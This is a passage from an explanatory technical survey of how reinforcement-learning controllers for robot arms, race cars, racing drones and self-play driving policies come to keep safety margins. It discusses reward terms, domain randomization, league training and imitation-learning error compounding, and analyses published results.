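At the default weight, the arm keeps only about 60% of the stated 80 mm distance. The penalty is quadratic and flattens out towards its outer edge, so the last few millimetres of clearance barely reduce it, while the detour still lengthens the path. A heavier weight brings the arm closer to 80 mm, but three of the ten policies with a weight of 3 hardly ever reached a goal. That is why the widest margin in the table comes with one of the lowest safe success rates, although its collision rate at 55 mm is only 1.4%.

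### Similar experiments

No independent replication of Hao's experiment has appeared, but several groups have run related tests in 2026. In the closest, *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained simulated robot arms with a penalty that begins at a set distance from a spherical obstacle and grows as any part of the arm gets closer. Their policies observe the obstacle, which appears in a new place each time. Policies trained with an obstacle radius of 2.5 cm collided in 3.7% of episodes at that size and 6.6% at 10 cm. Policies trained at 10 cm collided in 4.1%.

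The rise is much smaller than for Hao's policies without the distance terms, even though the radius quadrupled. But every policy trained with an obstacle also had the proximity penalty, so the experiment can't separate the penalty's effect on robustness from the effect of seeing the obstacle. Giving the policy the obstacle's size did not help, and Weihing and Eivazi think this is because the size never varied during training.

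Ikeshima and colleagues compared policies trained with and without a reward for moving in the direction a potential field would push the arm. They used a Franka arm that observes the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. In simulation, the reward raised collision-free reaching from 62% to 75% when the policy observed distances only at the arm's tip, and from 56% to 78% when it also observed them at four other points on the arm. On the real robot, the tip-only policies scored 60% without the reward and 40% with it, and the other two both scored 70%. Ten trials per policy are too few to show that the reward failed, but the results give no evidence that it helps outside the simulator.

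For drones, *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) added a penalty for speed near obstacles to a reward that already penalized flying towards them. As with Hao's arm, the benefit did not show in familiar conditions, where the policies trained with and without the penalty both collided in about 1% of flights. In unfamiliar, mostly denser scenes, with both policies commanded to fly at the same speeds, the penalty cut collisions from 8.4% to 2.6%. It gave no consistent benefit against obstacles crossing the drone's path, which neither policy had met in training.

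A policy that can see obstacles can cope with new sizes without a reward term for distance. *CMRL* (2026) trained drones among cylinders 10 to 50 cm wide, with a penalty for collisions but no distance term. Among cylinders 4 to 5 m wide, a basic policy succeeded in 39% of flights, while one with a short-term memory and an image encoder trained to preserve collision-relevant detail succeeded in 79%. Such improvements can't help Hao's arm because it can't see the pillars.

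### How far the result reaches

Hao's paper is a single-author preprint about one simulated task, although the code, trained policies and data are public. The simulation checks only the tip for collisions, so the rest of the arm could pass through a pillar without registering one. The margin also depends on the pillars staying roughly where they were in training. The 80 mm figure appears in the reward but not in the finished policy, which has no input for the pillars and no rule to check. If someone moved a pillar 20 cm to the side, the arm would still swing around the old position and might hit the pillar.

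Collisions have little consequence here, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the groups. When a pillar grows, the policy without the distance terms goes through its edge and usually still reaches the goal, whereas a real arm would stop or break something. Training can continue after a collision and still discourage contact more strongly. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated mobile robot carry on after a collision, but the learning algorithm treats each collision as the end of the episode, so rewards earned afterwards cannot make up for it. With one extra chance per episode, the robot's success rate in an unfamiliar environment was 80%, versus 74% with the usual immediate reset. Nobody has yet tried this method with Hao's pillars.

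Hao made no comparison with constrained training or safety filters. Hao also kept the pillar radius fixed during training, in order to test the policy on sizes it hadn't been trained on. If the radius had varied between 30 and 55 mm, a policy that couldn't see the pillars would have had to stay more than 55 mm from their centres to avoid the largest ones. That would leave a margin of at least 25 mm around a 30 mm pillar without any reward for distance, provided the penalty for collisions was large enough to make them worth avoiding.

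## Race cars and drones trained on varied physics

In domain randomization, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass or tyre friction at the start of each training episode, so the policy trains on a slightly different vehicle each time. Engineers use the method mainly because no simulator matches a real machine exactly. It can also produce a safety margin, because a path that barely keeps one vehicle on the track can send another off it.

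### From friction to distance

At speed v, the tightest corner a car can take has a radius of r = v²/(μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. Suppose a small car takes a right-angle corner at the limit of its grip, on a radius of 1 m. If friction is 4% lower than expected, the radius grows to 1.04 m and the car finishes the corner 4 cm further out. If friction is 20% lower, it finishes 25 cm further out. A policy can guard against this by entering the corner more slowly or by leaving room on the outside. Friction stays constant for the whole episode, so its effect builds up through the corner, as the effect of the steady crosswind does in the cliff-edge section.

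*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained in simulation with varied physics and then used to race a real 1/8-scale radio-controlled car. The track is L-shaped, 17 m long and 1 m wide. The policy's inputs include the car's speed, rotation and distance from the centreline, and the width and curvature of the track ahead. Every 0.05 seconds, the policy earns one point per metre of progress along the centreline. If the car leaves the track, the policy loses 1 point instead and the simulator puts the car back at a random spot.

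This reward doesn't depend on how close the car is to the boundary, so any margin is implicit. The penalty for going off is also small. At racing pace the car earns about 0.15 points per step, so the penalty cancels only a third of a second of driving. The total loss is probably larger. If the learning algorithm treats the reset as the end of an episode, as is usual, the policy also loses credit for all later progress, which is worth about 15 points with a discount factor of 0.99.

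The researchers multiplied parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.02, about 95% of the simulated cars are within 4% of the measured value, and with 0.1 they are within 20%. They trained some policies with only friction varied and others with every parameter of the vehicle model varied, including mass, inertia and weight distribution. They then tested each setting over 20 laps.

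As the variation in friction increased, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less beyond the boundary. Varying every parameter had a similar effect, but those policies were slower overall and strayed further than the ones trained with only friction varied, so more variation is not always safer. Czechmanowski and colleagues chose a friction variation of 0.02 as an acceptable compromise and used that policy in the rest of their experiments.

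The measure of straying was the distance the car went beyond the boundary, added up over time and averaged per lap. Like a collision rate, it stays at zero while the car is inside the track, however close to the edge it drives. The results show that the policies became more cautious, but not how much of that caution was leaving more room and how much was driving slower.

### One policy for every vehicle

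The policy has no memory beyond the last command, so it cannot work out how much grip a particular car has by comparing several seconds of steering with the car's response. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the slower laps to this, because the policy has to drive in a way that works for all the cars it might be controlling.

A rough calculation shows how much speed the policy gives up. A car's maximum cornering speed is proportional to the square root of friction. To keep all but the most slippery 2% or so of simulated cars on the track, a policy has to corner about 2% below the average car's limit when the standard deviation of friction is 0.02. The reduction grows to 5% at 0.05 and nearly 11% at 0.1. If the real car has average friction, it could have taken all of those corners faster.

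A policy with memory might recover some of that speed, but the evidence is mixed. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) gave a policy for simulated racing drones up to three past actions or states as extra inputs. In another version, they gave it the true parameters of the drone it was flying. None of these changes clearly improved its score. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result. Nobody has run the same comparison on the race car.

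### Against a planner and a human driver

Czechmanowski and colleagues compared their policy with a human driver and with model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans the next few seconds from a model and carries out the start of each plan. The predictive controller looked 2.67 seconds ahead and used the same vehicle model as the simulator. Its constraint on the track boundaries was soft, so it could plan a path across them but was penalised for doing so. The human driver had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars and had two hours to practise. All three drove 20 laps. The fastest laps in the table include only laps where the car stayed on the track, and the last column shows centimetres beyond the boundary multiplied by seconds spent there.

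| Driver | Fastest lap | Average lap | Straying per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.56 s | 5.77 s | 0.22 cm·s |
| Model predictive control | 5.64 s | 5.80 s | 0.08 cm·s |
| Human | 5.85 s | 5.94 s | 1.97 cm·s |
| Policy trained without actuator delays | 6.43 s | 6.79 s | 0.12 cm·s |

The learned policy's 0.22 cm·s is equivalent to being 1 cm over the line for about a fifth of a second per lap, and the human's figure to about two seconds. Czechmanowski and colleagues suggest that the driver struggled because the surface was more slippery than the carpeted tracks common in competitions.

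The policy set the fastest lap on this track, but its average lead over model predictive control was 0.04 seconds, well within the variation from lap to lap. It also strayed over the boundary more than two and a half times as much as the model predictive controller, which had a written rule about the boundary, while the policy had only learned to avoid a penalty. Training with more friction variation would probably have reduced the straying, but it could easily have eliminated the lead.

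The last row comes from a policy trained in a simulator that left out the delay between a command and the response of the steering and motor. It strayed about half as much as the main policy, but its average lap was 18% slower. A low straying score can therefore come from a poor simulator as well as from caution. The experiment also leaves out much of what makes driving dangerous. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position, nothing else was on the track, and the policy had trained on the same layout.

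### One policy for two drones

The margin is easier to see in drone racing because the drone has to fit through each gate. Ferede and colleagues raced two quadcopters, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, around a figure-eight course with gates 1.5 m across. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one. They trained a general policy on parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones. They also trained specialized policies for each drone, varying every parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30% in either direction.

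The table gives the crash rate over 1,000 simulated flights and the number of gates the real drone passed in 12 seconds, averaged over three flights.

| Policy | Simulated crashes, 3-inch | Real gates, 3-inch | Simulated crashes, 5-inch | Real gates, 5-inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5.4% | 31 | 1.2% | 46 |
| Specialized, 30% | 0.0% | 37 | 0.1% | 42 |
| Specialized, 20% | 0.0% | 35 | 0.3% | 48 |
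| Specialized, 10% | 0.3% | 39 | 1.5% | 46 |
| Specialized, 0% | 0.6% | 6 | 2.0% | 10 |

In simulation, the policies trained without variation crashed in at most 2% of flights and passed at least as many gates as any other policy. On the real drones, they soon began to miss gates, while policies trained with 10% variation could complete the course. The varied policies also coped with a draining battery, which weakens the motors. Over three flights, as the battery went from full to nearly empty, the number of gates passed never changed by more than one.

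Policies trained with more variation usually flew more slowly. On the 5-inch drone, the average real speed fell from 8.7 m/s at 10% variation to 7.0 m/s at 30%. The general policy was an exception, flying the same drone at 7.8 m/s after training on a much wider range. This may be because the specialized training varied each motor's effect separately, by up to 30%, while the general training kept the four motors fairly similar. A drone with badly mismatched motors is harder to control than one whose motors are evenly weak. Ferede and colleagues did not test this explanation.

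Ferede and colleagues compared the policies' paths with a calculated optimum. The fastest possible lap for the 5-inch drone takes 1.07 seconds in a model without air drag, while the best policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in real flight. They attribute most of the difference to the policies flying relatively far from the gate edges.

Most of the room the drones leave around the gates seems to come from the reward, which is a simpler explanation than varied physics. The reward measures progress towards the centre of the next gate. Over a whole approach, it adds up to the distance at the start minus the distance left when the drone crosses, so crossing 50 cm off-centre loses half a point. The centre of an opening is also the point farthest from its frame. When the researchers forced the calculated path through the gate centres, its lap time rose to 1.53 seconds, close to the policies'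 1.6. The policy trained without any variation passed the most gates in simulation, so it probably flew the fastest simulated lap, and even that lap was far from the optimum.

### A winner with a penalty for flying off-centre

Ferede and colleagues concluded that a better racing reward would encourage drones to fly closer to the gate edges. Much the same team at Delft University of Technology did the opposite for a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, penalizing the drone at each gate by a fixed weight times its distance from the centre. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes this drone, which won the main time trial and beat three human world champions in a knockout. It reached 100 km/h using one camera and its motion sensors. The rest of its reward covers progress, passing gates and crashing, and penalizes losing sight of the next gate and abrupt control.

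Bahnam and colleagues say this penalty is meant to discourage off-centre crossings. They don't explain why the progress reward was not enough, but their description of the system suggests a reason. The earlier drones got their positions from motion capture, while the Abu Dhabi drone had to estimate its position from camera images of the gates. The simulator used for training did not model the errors in those estimates, which were typically about 10 cm in a separate simulation of the estimation software. A policy trained with exact positions would gain little by staying away from a gate's frame, so the designers had to add an incentive to do so.

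The designers also made the gates smaller in training. The real openings were 1.5 m across, so the frame began 75 cm from the centre. Most policies trained with openings of 40 to 50 cm, and the simulator treated the drone as a single point, so a crossing more than 20 to 25 cm from the centre counted as a crash. Part of the difference of about half a metre allows for the drone's width, and the rest is an explicit margin.

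Bahnam and colleagues report no test with the off-centre penalty removed. Their slower policies were generally more reliable, but they changed the gate size, reward weights and amount of variation from one policy to the next, so their results can't show how much any single change contributed.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a distance term more directly. Its drones use a depth camera to race among randomly placed obstacles, and the reward includes a penalty that grows as the nearest surface gets closer. The policy trained with this penalty completed all ten simulated trials on each of three tracks. Removing the penalty lowered the average success rate to 37%, even though training still varied the obstacles and penalized crashes.

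Part of that drop may reflect slower learning rather than a missing margin. Removing the policy's short-term memory also reduced success, to 77%, and training on the hardest task from the start reduced it to zero. The distance term may also make a drone fly round the gate, because the gate is an obstacle and the drone loses points near any surface. Sun and colleagues had to balance this penalty against a reward for going through. A penalty based on the gate's centre avoids this side effect.

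### Outside the varied range

The protection can fail abruptly outside the training range. With 30% variation, the 3-inch drone's thrust parameter ran from 10.0 to 18.6 in training, while the 5-inch drone's started at 19.0. When Ferede and colleagues swapped the specialized policies between the two simulated drones, at least 99.8% of flights crashed. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, performance declined gradually. They trained with gates shifted by up to 30 cm in height and up to 1 m sideways. The success rate was 100% when they tested with gates shifted by up to 50 cm in every direction, and between 60% and 80% with shifts of up to 1 m in every direction.

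Bahnam and colleagues argue that their policies can handle conditions outside the range they were designed for. During their fastest lap, the measured forces at times differed from the model by more than 30%, and the drone still finished. But training had varied most parameters for that policy by 40% or more, so the conditions on that lap may have stayed within the training range.

Varying one quantity in training also gives little protection against errors in another. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained a second version of their race-car policy that set the wheel speed directly, rather than how fast it should change. The rest of the training was identical, and the two versions did about equally well in simulation. On the real track, the second version often ran more than 20 cm over the boundary and couldn't complete ten laps without crashing. Training with varied friction had not prepared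 it for how the real car would respond to abrupt speed commands.

For the Abu Dhabi drone, the missing quantity was error in the position estimate. All the competition policies completed about 90% of their flights in simulation with 30% variation in the physics, but Bahnam and colleagues found that these rates predicted real crashes poorly. The policy that won the time trial crashed in two of seven real flights, both times because violent manoeuvres overloaded the accelerometer and corrupted the position estimate. The team fixed the estimation software without changing the policy, and all three flights with the fix succeeded. On another flight, electrical interference spoiled 75% of the camera images. The drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

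An earlier system, Swift, did include such errors in training. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, recorded flights on the real track, measured how far the drone's position estimates and movements differed from what the simulator predicted, and added those differences to the simulator. Swift was rewarded for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the opponent and two from being slower.

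Measured errors are more realistic than guessed ones, but they are specific to the place where they were measured. Swift's vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if the lighting changes. They also did not train Swift to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots can often keep flying if the drone still works.

The caution also applies on every lap, whether or not it is needed. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, while Swift, which takes no account of its opponent, always flies for the fastest expected time. A policy trained on varied physics also cannot speed up when the grip is good or the battery is full, unless it can detect those conditions from its inputs. The Delft team worked around this by keeping several policies. They raced with the faster ones and used a slower one to recalibrate the camera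 by flying the course after a crash or repair.

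## Four racing drones that learn to avoid one another

Swift ignored its opponent, which does little harm once a drone is in front. But when four drones head for the same gate, flying close beside another drone is risky because it may swerve. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones for such races in simulation, then flew them against each other and against a human champion.

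The drones weigh 220 g and reach 22 m/s on a 75 m course with seven gates, each 1.5 m across. A race is three laps, or 21 gates. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the locations of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every other drone. It does not receive the other drones' intended paths.

### A league of opponents

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. League training adds other opponents. Geles and colleagues adapted their league training from a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II. They first trained 20 opponents, then froze their parameters. Four had learned to fly fast laps alone, with no information about other drones. The other 16 were snapshots, from various stages of training, of four drones that learned together, each with its own network.

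Next, a new policy learns in 144 simulated races at a time, each with three opponents. In 75% of draws, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy itself, and in the rest they come from the 20 fixed policies. The program saves a version every 100 training rounds, about 55 in total, and picks recent ones more often. By the end of training, the newest version is about 37 times as likely to be picked as the oldest.

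At first, the opponents are invisible and the learner can fly through them, so it learns the course before it has to avoid other drones. Later, the opponents become visible and solid. As training goes on, the gates shrink from double to normal size, and the share of episodes that begin at the starting line, where the drones are 1 m apart, rises from 5% to 95%.

The simulator also models downwash, the air that a drone's propellers push downwards. At every step it releases 96 particles beneath each rotor, at a speed of √(T/(2ρA)), where T is the thrust, ρ the density of air and A the area the propeller sweeps. For these drones, that is about 7 m/s when hovering and 18 m/s at full thrust. The particles spread out and slow down, and they disturb any drone that flies through them. Training takes about 27 hours on one graphics card, not counting the fixed opponents.

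### Fewer crashes at nearly the same speed

Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races with policies from five training methods. They measured race completion, the share of the 21 gates that a drone passes before a collision ends its flight. Policies trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds per lap, but failed to finish most of their races. The league policies averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion. Self-play without the 20 fixed opponents produced a lap time of 5.06 seconds and about 80% completion.

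The policies trained alone still took the most first places, and Geles and colleagues accept that these policies may be the better choice in a contest where only winning counts. The mixed field also favoured the league policies somewhat, because they had trained against two of the types in it, solo flyers and jointly trained drones, while the self-play policies had trained against neither.

In a separate test, each policy raced only against copies of itself, in fields of one to eight drones. Averaged over all field sizes, the crash rate was 23.3% for league policies and 78.0% for policies trained alone. The policies trained alone are a very weak baseline, because drones that run the same policy and cannot observe each other all choose the same line. When four of them raced, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%.

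### Races against a national champion

The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. He had flown the course in earlier studies and practised for two hours. Each trial in the table is one pilot's flight in one race, so the twelve drone trials in the last group come from only four races.

| Race | Pilot | Trials | Average completion | Best finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
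| Alone | Drone | 13 | 100% | 16.07 s |
| Alone | Human | 10 | 100% | 17.11 s |
| Two drones | Drones | 6 | 100% | 16.31 s |
| Three drones | Drones | 9 | 100% | 16.17 s |
| Four drones | Drones | 12 | 90.9% | 16.81 s |
| One drone, one human | Drone | 5 | 100% | 16.28 s |
| One drone, one human | Human | 5 | 53.3% | 17.09 s |
| Three drones, one human | Drones | 12 | 91.7% | 16.64 s |
| Three drones, one human | Human | 4 | 58.3% | 25.78 s |

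Schaepper finished ahead of a drone only once, when two drones collided and he came second. One drone touched his in a duel, and none did in the four-way races. He was usually behind and took bigger and bigger risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control.

These results support the paper's use of "superhuman" in its title as a description of the drones' speed. The evidence on safety is weaker because it comes from nine races by one person, Schaepper, who flew from a camera view while a motion-capture system gave the drones the position and velocity of everything in the air. He was also mostly behind, so he had few close encounters with the drones.

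The drones' best first lap took 5.54 seconds alone and 6.08 seconds in a field of four. Unlike Swift, these policies seem to give up some time when other drones are near.

### What the critic predicts

During training, a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total reward to expect from each situation. Geles and colleagues used it to examine a real flight in which one drone overtook another. For four moments in the flight, they held the opponents' positions and all the velocities fixed and calculated the critic's estimate for every place the overtaking drone could have been in a vertical plane.

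The critic's estimates are low around each opponent, and the low region extends ahead along the opponent's upcoming path. This shape suggests that the critic has learned that a position in front of a moving drone often leads to a collision a moment later. If it had learned only that closeness is bad, the region would extend about equally in all directions.

This is good evidence that training took the opponents' motion into account, but indirect evidence about the policy. The critic plays no part in the flight, but it influences the policy during training, and the overtaking drone did keep to the high-value regions. Geles and colleagues suggest that the network has implicitly learned a model of how the drones interact. The evidence would also fit a simpler explanation, that the critic just associates certain relative positions and velocities with crashes.

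### The distance term in the reward

Geles and colleagues write that their policies learn safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". Their reward function shows what they did specify. In the table, v is the drone's speed in m/s and d is the distance to the nearest opponent in metres.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Progress | +1 for each metre closer to the centre of the next gate |
| Rotation | −0.005 × rotation rate, each step |
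| Rank | +0.01 each step in first place, falling to +0.0025 in last place of four |
| Proximity | −(0.01v + 1) × exp(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1) each step, if d is below 0.2 |
| Collision with a drone | −1, and a further amount that grows with speed |

The proximity term is an explicit clearance criterion, so any margin the drones keep inside 20 cm is not implicit. The claim that they were never told to keep a margin is true only in the narrow sense that training sets no separate limit on a safety cost and no filter checks the drones' actions in flight.

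However, the term is weak over most of its range. At 15 m/s, about the average racing speed, a drone loses 0.001 points per step when d is 20 cm, 0.03 at 15 cm and 1.15 at 10 cm. It earns about 0.3 points per step from progress, and the penalty exceeds that only below 12 cm. The real drones are about 19 cm across, including the propellers. The paper does not specify whether d is the distance between the drones' centres. If it is, two drones flying side by side would touch while the penalty was still below 0.002 points.

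In a supplementary test, Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient that multiplies speed, originally 0.01. The drones flew more slowly and safely as it increased. The test never removed the proximity term, which would still deduct up to 1 point per step with the coefficient at zero. The same coefficient also scales part of the collision penalty, so the test changed both penalties at once. Nobody has reported how the drones fly without the proximity term.

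A collision carries a much larger penalty than the table shows. Nine times out of ten it ends the episode, and the drone loses all the progress it would have made afterwards, which is worth about 20 points at the discount factor of 0.985. The reward therefore gives the drone an incentive to leave room when its neighbour's path is uncertain, with or without the proximity term.

The downwash experiment gives the clearest example of an implicit margin. Two real drones flew circles of 3 m radius, one half a metre above the other, well outside the 20 cm range. The reward for this experiment encouraged a steady 2.5 m/s. A lower drone that had trained with simulated downwash sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air and held its height, although neither reward included a term for the wake. One that had trained without downwash stayed close to the upper drone or fell behind it, and its height varied.

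How much room the racing drones leave is still unknown. Geles and colleagues refer to "consistent safety margins" but report completion and crash rates, not clearances. They have published the motion-capture recordings, so someone could calculate the clearances from those.

### Drones that avoid only familiar partners

A good safety record can be misleading. The four drones that learned together avoided collisions almost perfectly when they raced one another, but when Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60%.

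The four drones had settled on different racing lines that fitted together. Suppose drone A always takes the inside of a turn and drone B always goes wide. They never meet, so neither has to learn what to do if they did. If all four drones are copies of A, they all take the inside. The course and physics are unchanged, so the distribution shift is entirely in the behaviour of the other drones. A test with the original partners would not have revealed the problem, because the good result depended on those partners.

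League training changes the opponents from race to race, which reduces this dependence on training conditions but does not remove it. In races with four copies of the same policy, a league policy and a policy trained by self-play alone each complete about 90% of the race. The league policy does better only in races with more drones.

With eight drones, the league policy's completion falls to 56%. The network can take in any number of opponents, but it never trained with more than three. Some decline is inevitable, since each drone now has seven neighbours. If every neighbour reduced completion by the same proportion, going from three to seven would lower it from 90% to about 78%, a much smaller drop than the actual one. Each extra neighbour may add more danger than the last, because a drone that dodges one can fly into another, or the policy may respond badly to more opponents than it trained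 with. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Geles and colleagues call the eight-drone performance competitive, although the average drone misses 44% of its gates.

The drones' performance also depends on how the network receives information about opponents. The main design uses an attention mechanism, which combines information about the other drones regardless of their number or order. Geles and colleagues also trained a league policy with a fixed list of ten opponent slots, most of them empty. This policy crashed into gates more often than into opponents, so the extra inputs had disrupted its flying as well as its avoidance.

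### Cars that train in their own traffic

An Apple project is a cleaner test of whether the presence of other agents alone can teach a controller to keep a safety margin, because its reward has no term for distance from other vehicles. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to control every car, bicycle and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 of them on a map. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on eight graphics processors.

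The reward covers reaching goals, making progress, comfort, red lights, reversing and leaving the road. The penalty for a collision is between 0 and 3 points, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed, and there is no penalty for a near miss. The policy also earns reward for driving near the middle of its lane, which keeps it away from the road edge and from cars in other lanes, so some of its clearance is explicitly rewarded. But no term specifies how much room to leave when passing a parked car or crossing a junction.

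The weights of most of these terms vary from car to car. Each car observes its own weights but not those of other cars, so it may meet one that gives little weight to collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of cars blind to other traffic at times and had up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They left those cars' experience out of the training data, so the policy learned to cope with erratic drivers without learning to drive erratically itself.

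They then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks that other groups built. In Waymax, which starts from recorded traffic, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%, compared with 4.6% for a policy trained by behaviour cloning. In nuPlan, another simulator built on recorded drives, it collided in 15 of 1,118. The researchers reviewed every collision and published the videos. In their judgement, the policy could have avoided only five of the 187 collisions in Waymax and none of the 15 in nuPlan.

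One part of the nuPlan score measures near misses by checking whether the car leaves enough time before a possible collision. The policy scored 93.8 out of 100 and PDM-Hybrid, a leading planner made for that benchmark, scored 93.5, so self-play had produced about as much caution in traffic as careful design.

The best-known figure from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 3 million km between incidents, comes from a different test in which copies of the policy drove among themselves. The researchers set every car to its most cautious collision weight, removed the random disturbances, and altered the observations so that vehicles seemed 10 cm larger on each side. This last change adds an explicit margin at run time, much as an engineer might program a mobile robot to treat walls as thicker than they are. The figure therefore measures how safe the policy is with added clearance and among copies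 of itself, not how safe it would be among human drivers.

### Unfamiliar traffic

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their better policy collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios, about five times the Gigaflow rate. In the 56 failures they examined, the car hit the road edge after driving too close to it in 18%, left too little room when passing another vehicle in 13%, and hit a vehicle that braked in 14%. The policy had a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and had trained on only 57 years of driving, so more training might widen its margins.

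Another finding is harder to attribute to scale. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the line changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to settle who goes first at junctions by a convention that human drivers do not share. In tests with other simulated traffic, a car driven by the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and neither vehicle moved out of the way.

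Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this kind of dependence by changing the surrounding traffic. On 1,000 difficult scenarios, their self-play policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars driven by self-play and 38.8 among cars replaying recorded human routes. They conclude that such policies overfit to their training partners. Part of the drop may instead occur because replayed cars never react. Four of the five planners tested scored lower among them, all except a model trained to imitate recorded human driving. A rule-based planner, which had no training partners, fell 29%, from 29.1 to 20.6, compared with 35% for the self-play policy. The self-play policy still scored higher than the rule-based planner in both kinds of traffic.

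Other groups are trying to make the partners more varied or more human. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all its road users the same kind of dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and gives each its own dynamics, rewards and goals. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned through self-play carries over to real camera images once the perception module has adapted to them.

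*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may act in ways people cannot predict, and uses a model of human driving to keep them closer to human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, with 100 training maps, adding just 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions in simulated traffic from 28.9% to 16.8% of scenarios, while adding three hours cut them only to 21.8%. Using 10,000 maps and no human driving reduced the rate to 3.2%.

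## Cars that copy human drivers

Policies trained by imitation copy people who already drive with some caution, whereas self-play policies learn caution from simulated traffic. If a driver leaves about a metre when passing parked vans, a policy trained on recordings of those drives learns to leave about the same margin, although nobody measured the gap or set it as a target.

### Why copying is least reliable near danger

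An imitation loss, the number that training tries to reduce, typically measures how far the policy's planned path is from the driver's. An error of 20 cm towards a van counts the same as an error of 20 cm away from it. Suppose the policy's sideways errors are normally distributed around the driver's path with a standard deviation of 20 cm, so that its average clearance matches the driver's. Where the driver left 1 m, the policy hits a van only if it errs by five standard deviations, which almost never happens. In a narrow street where the driver left 30 cm, an error of 1.5 standard deviations is enough, so the policy hits about 7% of the vans.

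The driver could safely leave 30 cm because a careful person steers more accurately than the policy does. In terms of the formula from the cliff-edge section, the policy copies a margin that suits the driver's σ, but its own σ is larger.

Careful demonstrations contain few near misses, which adds to the problem. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program, which always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller often got stuck right against an obstacle because no example began from that position. Adding more demonstrations did not help, since the program jumped early in those as well.

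### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage such gaps can do. Suppose a policy must make T decisions in a row and, in the situations the driver encountered, makes the wrong choice with probability ε per decision. Its first mistake can take it outside those situations, and in the worst case every remaining decision is then wrong.

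A first mistake at decision t can therefore lead to T − t + 1 wrong decisions. Adding up these possibilities, each with a probability of about ε, gives roughly εT²/2. The formal result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost over T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, π is the policy and π* is the driver. The extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon T.

For example, a policy might make five decisions per second and get one in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations. The table gives its expected number of wrong decisions.

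| Drive | Decisions | If each mistake stays isolated | If every decision after the first mistake is wrong | Upper bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40 s | 200 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 80 s | 400 | 0.04 | 7.9 | 16 |

Real driving falls between the two middle columns, because a car that drifts 10 cm in a wide lane can usually return to its path. Ross and Bagnell's bound describes the worst case, though some tasks do reach its quadratic growth.

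*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that a different loss can remove the harmful dependence on the horizon when the set of possible actions is limited, but describes that setting as a poor fit for continuous control, which includes steering and braking. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that is stable by itself. It also finds that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem.

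### Collecting corrections

Ross and colleagues get that wider coverage from the policy's own mistakes. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it drive. The expert then labels every situation the policy got into with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds those labels to the training data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

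One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With plain copying, extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert drove nearly the same lap each time. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

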